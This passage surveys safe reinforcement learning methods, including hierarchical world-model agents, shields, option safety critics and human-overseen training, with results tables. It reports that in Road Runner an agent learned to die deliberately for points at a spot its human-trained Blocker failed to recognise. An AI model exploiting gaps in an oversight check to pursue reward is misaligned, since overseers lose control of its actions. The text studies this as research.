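On long tasks, an agent can divide the route into subgoals, which are intermediate points to reach. Several earlier methods combined a hierarchy with cost limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) applied one to tasks that are hard to explore. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) presented one that can adjust to a new cost limit without retraining. *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe HIRO, in which a safety layer corrects the lower level's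 actions but does not stop the upper level from proposing a dangerous subgoal.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) adds safety to both levels of a hierarchical agent. In its method, ITES, the upper level proposes a subgoal every k steps and the lower level tries to reach it. Each subgoal amounts to an option that can start anywhere, heads for one point and ends after k steps. The upper level is the policy over options, except that it can propose any point instead of choosing from a short list.

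The upper level learns by reducing a loss, a number that is lower for better subgoals. For state s and subgoal g, it is

Loss(upper) = −Q(s,g) + β₁ Far(s,g) − β₂ Safe(g,s) + λK(s,g)

Q is the expected task reward. Far is a penalty for subgoals that the agent can't reach in about k steps. Safe is the cost model's estimate of the probability that the subgoal is safe, and K is the expected cost over the rest of the episode. The designer fixes the weights β₁ and β₂, but λ changes during training. It rises when K is above the cost limit d and falls when K is below d, but it never drops below zero.

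The cost model alone was not enough. In Gorbov and colleagues' work, the upper level proposed points that were safe but lay behind obstacles, so reaching them could be dangerous. K addresses this by including the cost of reaching the point, but the agent has to learn K from costs it has actually incurred.

The lower level has its own loss for choosing a primitive action a:

Loss(lower) = −Q(s,a,g) − β₃ Safe(sₙ,s)

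Here Q is the expected reward for getting closer to the subgoal. To find sₙ, the world model simulates n steps of the lower level's current policy, where n is a random number from 1 to k − 1. The cost model then rates sₙ. During training, these ratings push the policy toward safer moves. When the agent acts, it takes the action its policy chooses, with no further check that could block it.

Rating one random step of an imagined run gives, on average, the mean rating of all its steps. Gorbov and colleagues tried adding up the ratings of every step instead, but training became less stable and the agent less safe. Averaging has a weakness when a single step can be fatal. If one of 19 imagined steps is certain to be a violation and the others are safe, the average safety is still about 0.95. Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities, as Ascari and colleagues do for options, would give zero.

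### Results in mazes and a pushing task

Two of the three main tests used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk through a C-shaped or a W-shaped maze. Each step too close to a wall added 1 to the episode's cost, and an episode lasted at most 500 steps. In the third test, a robot arm with seven joints had to push an object to a target, and each step the object spent in a hazardous area added 1 to the cost. The table gives the success rate after training, followed by the cost per episode and its spread across five training runs. CUP and FOCOPS are constrained learning methods that use neither subgoals nor a world model.

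| Method | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | Pushing (limit 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITES | 0.88; 15.2 ± 17.3 | 0.35; 183 ± 16.5 | 0.42; 12.8 ± 0.9 |
| SafeDreamer | 0; 13 ± 18.1 | 0; 216.3 ± 199 | 0; 6.7 ± 2.7 |
| CUP | 0; 6.8 ± 22.4 | 0; 103.5 ± 21.5 | 0.01; 46.1 ± 0.4 |
| FOCOPS | 0; 19.4 ± 50.9 | 0; 141 ± 26 | 0; 55.8 ± 1.7 |

In the C-shaped maze, the other three methods kept costs low mainly because the ant stood still. The reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, so a detour around a wall at first lowered the reward. Subgoals helped the ant take the detour anyway.

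The subgoals probably account for most of the success. HRAC, the hierarchical method that ITES extends, has no safety terms, and it reached the goal in the C-shaped maze about as often as ITES did. So did a version of HRAC with a simple cost penalty. The cost model and world model improved safety in that maze, where Gorbov and colleagues report 42% fewer cost violations.

ITES's average costs meet the limits. The paper also reports that ITES met them consistently across training runs, but in the C-shaped maze one standard deviation above the average is 32.5, well over the limit of 25. The limit in the W-shaped maze is generous. A cost of 183 means the ant spent at least 37% of its steps too close to a wall, and it still failed about two times in three.

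In a separate driving test, ITES stayed out of the forbidden zone and earned a reward of 750, compared with 216 for Safe HIRO. Safe HIRO did better on the benchmark's own safety measure, which also depends on speed and distance to the walls. But Safe HIRO needs a cost signal that changes smoothly, such as distance to the walls, and could not train when the signal indicated only whether a violation had occurred.

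### Why short subgoals help

In the C-shaped maze, Gorbov and colleagues switched off the safety terms one level at a time. The upper level's terms substantially reduced safety cost both during and after training. The lower level's term reduced it further and made the results more consistent. Without that term, the ant could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal.

They also removed the upper level in PointGoal1, a simpler navigation task from Safety Gym, and kept the imagined check. The agent committed many more safety violations. Without the upper level, the agent could predict only ten steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became very inaccurate over longer runs.

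Prediction errors grow because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. If an error grows by 10% per step, 1 cm becomes 2.6 cm after 10 steps, 6.7 cm after 20 and about 138 metres after 100. With a subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, the model only has to be accurate over those steps, and the next prediction starts from where the agent really is. The upper level still has to judge the rest of the route using its estimate K, so with short subgoals the long-range judgement depends on real costs instead of imagined steps.

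A hierarchy isn't always necessary. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) had already introduced SPOWL, an agent with a world model but no subgoals. On PointGoal1, SPOWL earned a reward of 26.9 with a safety cost of 1.5, while ITES earned 19.6 with a cost of 32.8. SPOWL also did better on both measures in a similar task with a car. The comparison is rough, because ITES was allowed a cost of 40 while SPOWL aimed for almost none, and the ITES paper does not test the two side by side. Still, the argument for using ITES depends on its results in the longer tasks.

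### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

ITES begins with 30,000 random steps in the real environment (here, the simulator), equivalent to 60 full-length episodes in the maze. The cost model and the world model train on these steps before the policies start learning. At that point, the cost model identifies only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. It needs about 500,000 steps to become competent.

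Even that result may be too favorable, because Gorbov and colleagues measured competence on states that a randomly moving ant had reached, and such an ant probably doesn't get far from its starting point. The ant also can't see the walls. It observes its own position and how its joints are moving, so the cost model has to learn which coordinates are dangerous, which would be of little use in a different maze.

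The cost model trains on a store with a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states. Like Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer, this keeps rare violations from being outnumbered by harmless steps. The agent can use each violation many times and apply it to any imagined route that passes through the same place, including routes it has never taken. But in ITES the unsafe states come from the agent's own violations, so the agent still has to experience some harm to learn to predict it.

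The harm could be large even if the agent kept to its limit. In the C-shaped maze, 500,000 steps make 1,000 full-length episodes. An agent that incurred exactly the permitted cost of 25 in each episode would spend 25,000 steps too close to a wall before its cost model became competent. The published tables for ITES give only the cost after training, so they don't show how much the agent incurred during training.

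For SPOWL and SafeDreamer, Latyshev and colleagues do report the average cost per step over 5 million training steps. Multiplying the two gives a rough total. TD-MPC2, a world-model agent that ignores safety, is included for comparison:

| Task | Agent | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
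| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| PointGoal2 (more obstacles) | TD-MPC2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 820,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 110,500 |
| | SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 140,000 |

In PointGoal2, SafeDreamer accumulated a safety cost of about 110,500 during training but incurred none by the end. Huang and colleagues had reported safe behaviour from the beginning of training, but they mostly used camera images, while Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent distance readings and data on its own movement. SafeDreamer and SPOWL both incurred far less cost than TD-MPC2. In PointGoal1, SPOWL's total cost was about three quarters lower than TD-MPC2's, and it lost almost no reward.

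SPOWL plans only three steps ahead. It follows a plan only if the plan's estimated reward is at least as high as that of a cautious policy and its estimated danger is no higher. In effect, the cautious policy sets a limit on danger that changes as the agent learns. Fixed limits worked less well. As with Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic, early estimates of danger were high, so a strict limit blocked nearly everything the agent might try, while a looser limit let violations rise steeply. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may still break safety rules early in training, and that an accurate world model requires encounters with potentially unsafe states.

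Once an accurate model exists, practising inside it does no harm. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents that trained entirely in a learned simulator entered no unsafe states, while an agent trained in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass it should have avoided. This comparison excludes any harm that occurred during data collection for the simulator.

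### Caution where the model is unsure

A world model is least reliable in places the agent has rarely visited. Planning makes this worse because a planner picks the candidate with the best prediction, so it tends to pick candidates whose predictions are too optimistic. One way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models on the same data. Their predictions usually agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce.

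Suppose five models predict costs of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for a crossing, and the limit is 0.3. An agent that uses the average, 0.2, will cross, but one that uses the highest prediction, 0.7, will not. ITES averages its networks' predictions, so it ignores disagreement among them that can signal danger.

The agent in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) considers only policies whose worst-case cost, across all plausible models, is within the limit. Like SafeMDP, it explores where it is least certain, so that more policies gradually meet this condition. The paper proves that, with high probability, such an agent stays within its limit in every episode if it is given an initial set of safe policies and the environment changes smoothly.

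In two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no cost during learning. A version that planned with the average prediction did incur costs, so the caution prevented them, but it also lowered the final reward.

For tasks with camera images, the researchers switched to neural networks. An untrained network cannot predict danger, so they gave every agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, and afterwards ActSafe committed violations much less often than the other methods. It represents practice under supervision, but it is over six times as long as the random phase in ITES.

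SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' method that can hand control to a cautious policy, starts with that policy instead of a warm-up and uses a world model to find a better one. An imagined run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely collect more reward by itself. In the simulated tests, SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout training. Wendl and colleagues had usually trained the cautious policy in a simulator with slightly different physics, though in one test they trained it on 2 million recorded steps.

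An agent can learn about danger from other agents' accidents. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model for driving on other drivers' failures in a simulator. Some failures came from partly trained drivers, and others occurred when a script disturbed the car's actions. The simulator kept running until the consequences of each failure were clear, and an expert driver labelled every state with the action it would have taken. The model could therefore learn both what a mistake leads to and what to do instead, whereas an agent that crashes by itself learns only that it crashed.

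When the SAFER agent plans, it subtracts a penalty for predicted collisions from the predicted reward. In the driving simulator CARLA, it completed 95% of its routes on average, more than any other method in the comparison. It also keeps learning from its own driving, since the recorded failures can't cover every situation it will meet. The expert in CARLA was a reinforcement learning agent, of a kind that Qu and colleagues say takes millions of simulated steps to train. Some of the accidents that SAFER's knowledge depends on therefore happened while the expert was learning to drive.

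## Simulations in which safety rules are given in advance

People often know about a danger before a robot meets it. The designer of the delivery robot, for example, already knows that the river is deadly and can write a rule against entering it. But the rule doesn't specify which options end in the river. A shield is a component that applies safety rules by blocking an agent's unsafe choices or making them less likely.

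### Shields built from a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to keep an agent from breaking safety rules while it learns. Their method needs the rules, written in a formal language called temporal logic, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and finds every state from which the environment could force a violation. A component called a shield then blocks any action that might lead to one of those states.

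One of their examples is a tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and the agent can learn this limit without the tank overflowing.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent can still be punished for the action it proposed, and so learn to avoid an action it has never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the finished policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In their driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end.

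The method depends on a model of what is unsafe, and Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some approximate model is unavoidable. Such a shield is also strict. It would rightly close the icy bridge, but also a bridge that fails once in a million crossings.

A milder kind of shield blocks an action only if the risk of a violation within a set number of steps exceeds a limit. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tried limits of 0, 3% and 5% over 20 steps on a simulated drone that delivered packages between buildings in the wind. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. The agents that could take a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the agent without a shield and the agent that could take no risk.

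A limit on each decision doesn't stop small risks from adding up. With a limit of 0.1, the shield would let the robot cross ten bridges in a row that each have a risk of 0.06, because after each one it could still take the road for the rest of the trip. A robot that crosses all ten has an accident 46% of the time.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every policy that stays within that limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to a north bridge or a south bridge, both of which always collapse when crossed, and the limit on the probability of an accident is 0.5. A policy that crosses only one of the two bridges has an accident half the time, which is within the limit. A shield that allows both of these policies must allow crossing at both bridges, so it also allows a policy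 that crosses whichever bridge the robot reaches and therefore always has an accident.

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent that chooses between two roads and then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state.

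| Shield | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Looks 6 to 75 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Looks 100 steps or more ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% |

Choosing a road here amounts to starting a 100-step option, and the shield had an effect only when it evaluated the whole option.

Brorholt and colleagues gave their agent the possible transitions between states, but it had to learn their probabilities by exploring. It explored on 5% of steps, when it could pick any action, including those the shield would otherwise block. Without this freedom, the shield could keep the agent out of safe areas, because it can't distinguish a known risk from a lack of data. The researchers say that safety during training competes directly with finding a good policy.

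### Judging one step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) reduced what the designer has to supply. Its shield needs no full model of the environment. It estimates the safety of only the next step, by combining logical rules with sensor readings that may be uncertain. In the paper's example, a car's sensor gives an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

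The shield uses these probabilities to change the agent's policy:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) × π(a|s) / Σ P(safe|s,a′) × π(a′|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy picks action a, and π⁺(a|s) is the probability after shielding. The sum over all actions a′ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the car's policy accelerated half the time and all its other actions were safe, the shield would reduce the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%.

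Yang and colleagues proved that, by the shield's estimates, the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. The agent can still choose a risky action after the reweighting if the reward is high, so they also penalised unsafe policies during learning. Across three simulated tasks, their agent had about half as many violations during training as an agent with no safety mechanism.

A one-step shield barely changes the agent's choice at the icy bridge. The first step onto the ice is safe with probability 0.9 and the first step onto the road with probability 1, so the shield shifts an even chance of choosing either route to 47% for the bridge and 53% for the road. On the second plank, going on and turning back are equally risky, so the shield doesn't change the odds of choosing either.

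Looking further ahead helps, but the computation quickly becomes slow. In a game modelled on *Pacman*, Yang and colleagues found about 30% fewer violations when the shield looked three steps ahead instead of one. Evaluating the rules took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

### From steps to options

Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), the method that Ascari and colleagues propose, keeps the one-step rules but learns the long-term risk from experience. The designer supplies the options, and the method leaves their internal policies alone, whereas Safe Option-Critic changes them. As in the original bridge example, the safety of an option is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

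P(safe|s,o) = E[ P(safe|s₀,a₀) × P(safe|s₁,a₁) × … ]

The product runs until the option ends, which gave 0.59 for the icy bridge.

With β(s′) again as the probability that the option ends in the next state s′, a second equation gives the same quantity one step at a time:

P(safe|s,o) = E[ P(safe|s,a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe|s′,o) ) ]

The safety of an option from a given step is the safety of that step, multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps if the option continues. On the last plank of the icy bridge, the safety of finishing the crossing is 0.9. One plank earlier it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and by the same calculation it is 0.59 at the start.

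Ascari and colleagues proved that if every option ends within N steps, this equation has exactly one solution. Applying it repeatedly reaches that solution in at most N rounds, whatever the first guess. For the five-step bridge, the estimate for the whole crossing develops like this:

| Round | First guess 0.5 everywhere | First guess 1 everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
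| 3 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The correct value moves back from the far bank by one plank per round and reaches the start in the fifth round. The limit on length is necessary because, for an option that waits forever in a safe place, the equation reduces to x = x, which every number satisfies.

Calculating the average in the equation would require the probabilities of the next states. The agent avoids this by learning from the states it actually reaches. It keeps a safety critic for options, whose current estimate is P̂(safe|s,o), and updates it after every step:

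y = P(safe|s,a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P̂(safe|s′,o) )

P̂(safe|s,o) ← P̂(safe|s,o) + α [ y − P̂(safe|s,o) ]

This update has the same form as Sutton and colleagues' intra-option update, except that it multiplies by each step's probability of being safe instead of adding the step's reward. The critic learns from the rules' estimate of that probability, P(safe|s,a), which the one-step shield already supplies, whereas the action-level safety critics described earlier learn from actual violations.

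The critic's correct output for an option doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses that option, so the researchers can train the critic on data from any policy over options, either before the task (pretraining) or during it (online learning).

### Reweighting is not a ban

The shield multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results, just as the one-step shield does for actions. If the robot's policy picks the icy bridge and the road equally often, the probability of choosing the bridge after shielding is

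(0.59 × 0.5) / (0.59 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.37

So the robot still starts across the ice on 37% of icy trips, and the chance of an accident per trip falls from 20% to 15%. If the robot's own policy chose the bridge 90% of the time, the shield would lower that only to 84%. The shield rules out an option entirely only if that option's estimated safety is zero.

The shield also does not account for how bad an accident would be. On the damp bridge, where accidents are rare but very severe, the correct safety estimate is 0.999. If the robot were equally likely to choose the bridge or the road, the shield would barely change those odds, although the robot should take the road.

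In the paper, the neural network version of the critic raises its output to a power k, which is 4 on one test map and 2 on the other. This makes very small probabilities easier for the network to represent. To output one in a million, its internal score must reach about −13.8 without the power but only −3.4 with k = 4. The power does not make the shield stricter, because the network applies it before training compares the output with the target. The network therefore still learns the value 0.59, and the robot still chooses the bridge 37% of the time. If the shield instead raised a finished estimate of 0.59 to the fourth power, the result would be 0.12, and the robot would choose the bridge only 11% of the time.

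A shield can instead keep risk within a fixed limit. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget and mixes in the safest known action just often enough to stay within it. With a budget of 0.1 per icy trip and an accurate critic, this rule would reduce crossings from 50% to 24%, the same share as under the constrained MDP earlier. The paper proves a bound on the expected cost during training, but the bound is weaker when the critic is less accurate.

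### Tests in a grid city

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in the simulator from *LogiCity* (2024), a grid city whose traffic follows logical rules. The agent isn't given the rules in the simulator's original tasks, but in these tests the shield had its safety rules from the start. The agent had to get from a fixed starting cell to a fixed goal, and earned a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise. Half of the episodes took place during "school time", when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The agent had four options, each of which took it to the next intersection in one direction.

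The large map had 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter. The stochastic map had 23 × 23 cells, and the agent had a 0.3 probability of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

On the large map, POS with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. The table shows the other reductions in cumulative violations that the paper reports:

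| POS compared with | Large map, online | Stochastic map, online | Stochastic map, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options with no safety mechanism | 87% | not given | not given |
| Options with a cost limit (Lagrangian) | 83% | 80% | 99% |
| Options with a penalty for violations | never solved the task | 79% | 99% |
| Single steps with a one-step shield | never solved the task | 75% | 98% |

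The Lagrangian method learns a penalty for cost and raises it whenever the agent exceeds its limit.

In the paper's tuning runs on the large map, the Lagrangian agent had about 770 violations in 500,000 steps, so an 83% reduction would leave POS with about 130. In similar tuning runs, the agent with a simple penalty had about 140 violations but never reached the goal, even when the penalty was only 0.1. POS therefore had about as few violations as this agent, but it completed the task. On the stochastic map, the Lagrangian agent had about 77 violations in tuning, which implies about 15 for POS with online learning.

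These results support the claim that judging whole options makes training safer, but they don't fully isolate the cause. The agent with the one-step shield chose single steps, while the POS agent chose options. The 75% reduction on the stochastic map therefore combines the effect of having options with the effect of judging them as a whole. Testing a one-step shield inside each option would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this test. The comparison with unshielded options avoids this problem because both agents have the same options.

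On the large map, a successful trip takes roughly 100 steps and the only reward comes at the end, which is probably why agents that chose one step at a time never learned to reach the goal. With options, the same trip takes far fewer decisions.

The results with a pretrained critic need more caution because the paper counts violations only over the 500,000 steps of the main run and gives no count for the pretraining data. The "almost no violations" on the large map and the 98% reduction on the stochastic map therefore leave out any violations that occurred during pretraining. The online results are a better guide for an agent that has to learn while operating.

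### Learning from a warning before any harm

The option critic's main advantage over learning from accidents is that it can learn from a safe crossing. Suppose a rule correctly gives each step on the damp bridge a safety of 0.9998, so that a crossing fails one time in 1,000. Even on a safe crossing, every step produces a target slightly below 1. With a step size of 1, the critic's estimate is correct after five crossings, during which the chance of an accident is 0.5%. A robot that learns only from accidents would need about 1,000 crossings on average to get its first evidence.

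The advantage is smaller when the danger is high. The robot would have only a 7% chance of crossing the icy bridge five times without an accident. The critic would start to learn from the first step, but the robot would probably have an accident before the critic's estimate was right. Pretraining the critic in a simulator would be better, because the steps there carry the same warnings and a fall does no damage.

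The grid city tests didn't use this advantage. Their rules gave a safety of 0 to moving into a cell with a pedestrian or into the military zone, and a safety of 1 to every other move. Ascari and colleagues also assumed that the sensors made no errors, so any move with a safety below 1 was a forbidden one. Because the critic trained on moves the agent had made, its first evidence against an option came from a violation. After that, it could pass the low estimate back to earlier states and to similar ones, which would explain why the agent needed far fewer violations than the others but still had some.

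A small change could avoid many of these violations. The rules can evaluate a move before the agent makes it, and if the result is 0, the target is 0 whatever happens next. The agent could therefore record the 0 and stop the option before entering the forbidden cell. Yang and colleagues' agent already uses the rules this way for single steps, since its shield evaluates every available action, including those the agent doesn't take. On the stochastic map, inertia could still carry the agent into a pedestrian after it decided to stop the option, so it would also have to learn to stop it earlier.

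### When the rules are wrong or missing

Errors in the rules make the critic's estimate wrong, and even small ones compound with each step. If the rules give each icy step a safety of 0.99 instead of the true 0.9, the critic will learn that the probability of a safe crossing is 0.95 instead of 0.59. With equal starting odds, the shielded robot would then choose the bridge 49% of the time.

The estimate can also be too pessimistic, because multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that there is no ice on the bridge, but is certain to fall off if there is. The crossing is safe with probability 0.9. If the rules include the same 10% chance of ice at each of the five steps, the critic's estimate is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

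If no rule covers ice, every step onto it has a safety of 1. The critic then learns that crossing is perfectly safe, and accidents don't correct it because its target uses the rules' estimate instead of the actual outcome. The robot could learn to avoid the bridge only through its ordinary reward. In this respect, the critic is worse than one that learns from accidents.

Older shields have the same weakness. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield does not protect against a state that its model wrongly marks as harmless. An incomplete set of rules can even increase violations. In Yang and colleagues' car racing task, the sensors detected grass beside the track but not the car's inertia. A shield that simply rejected unsafe actions led to 18% more violations than no shield, even though its sensor readings were perfect. The probabilistic shield, combined with the penalty for unsafe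 policies, halved violations in the same task. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the probabilistic shield let the agent act slightly unsafely and learn from the results, which the strict shield prevented.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that repairs its rules while the agent runs. When the rules no longer allow the agent to do its task, the shield weakens one of them. This helps when rules are too strict, but it doesn't add rules for dangers the designer forgot.

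*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) addresses missing rules more directly by having agents write their own in plain language, using only a yes-or-no danger signal. After one round of experience, one agent had written a rule that certain cells were dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. An agent could use such a rule to judge options it had never tried, but writing the rule requires a danger signal. If that signal comes only after a harmful move, at least one agent has to make the move.

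## Evidence from human warnings, recorded data and physical machines

A human overseer can warn an agent before it makes a harmful move. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. At every step, the overseer saw the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would have been catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The agent could therefore learn to avoid catastrophic actions without carrying them out.

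The program stored each proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. It used these records to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker did well on examples held back from its training, it took over from the person. Missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers first set the Blocker to block actions even when it estimated a low risk, then raised this threshold only until the agent could learn the game.

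The researchers chose what to count as a catastrophe. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, avoid shooting its own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and avoid losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching slowed-down games for the first 4.5 hours of training. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from 50 to one per 10,000 frames.

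Agents that were heavily penalized for each catastrophe, but not blocked, never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues traced this to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. A trained agent still proposed a catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes while it kept learning. It stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its most probable action. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, like a shield.

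*Road Runner* also showed that a Blocker can fail when harm brings reward, because the agent's ordinary exploration can find dangers the Blocker misses. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

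### The overseer's time

In this method the overseer pays for the knowledge of danger with time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost as

time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

For *Pong* this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four hours. But once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A careful agent therefore takes much longer to supervise than a reckless one, because the overseer spends nearly all the time watching harmless behaviour. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that the overseer would have to watch for at least a year with the algorithms of the time.

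The overseer's job was also easier in the games than it would be with options, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a single last-moment correction could prevent. Once the delivery robot is on the third icy plank, the overseer has no safe action to send. A person overseeing options would have fewer choices to check, but would have to recognize that the whole crossing is dangerous before the robot leaves the near bank.

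*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that when physical robots learn with human correction, the operator generally has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the right action. Its method gives these tasks to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps the person as a backup. This saves labour, but the second agent must also learn to recognise danger.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

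Saunders and colleagues' overseers had to wait for the agent to try something dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a method, ReQueST, in which a program generates the dangerous situations. ReQueST first trains a world model on recorded movement. The program then generates imagined runs, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and the agent uses both models to plan its actions.

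To choose what to ask about, the program searches for the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the run according to the world model, and λ sets how realistic the run has to be. J measures how useful the question would be, and the program uses four versions of it in turn. One favours runs for which several reward models predict different rewards, and another favours runs unlike any the user has labelled. A third favours high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. The last favours low predicted reward, which shows the user suspected dangers to confirm.

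A world model can contain an unsafe state that nobody has visited. The model only has to describe the state well enough for a person to recognise it, and needs no information about whether it is safe. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation test, a state was just a pair of coordinates. The agent trained from the bottom left corner, close to its goal, and seldom went near a trap in the top right. With λ at zero, the program could place an imagined agent at any coordinates, including inside the trap, and request a label from the user. The user knew where the trap was and supplied all the knowledge of danger.

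The researchers then started the agent in the top right corner, where it had to go around the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. With two other methods, people could label only states the agent had visited. Those methods identified no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Leike and Reddy (2019) report in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that ReQueST's agent was less reliable at finishing the task than at avoiding the trap, reaching the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of tests.

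Imagining an unvisited state is harder when the state is a picture, because the person judging it may not be able to make sense of an unrealistic one. In a car racing game, ReQueST worked best when the imagined runs were possible under the world model.

These tests replaced the human user with a program and used random exploration to collect data for the world model. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this exploration may enter unsafe states. They argue that the same world model can serve any number of later tasks, so the harm happens once. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations instead.

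### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues took up that suggestion. Their agent saw a simulated 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay safe. Contractors then spent ten hours judging imagined videos. For each video, they drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

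Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Contractors' mistakes caused all of ReQueST's training falls, and the researchers had not pushed the contractors hard to be careful. The finished agent made very few errors but collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

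The contractors sometimes fell, so the world model might have learned about danger from their accidents. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every recording that contained an unsafe state, retraining the world model, collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model. The agent's safety did not change significantly. Safe recordings still show the edge coming closer, and a person who sees that in an imagined video knows what lies beyond the edge. The agent learns to turn back before it reaches a state that was missing from the world model's training data.

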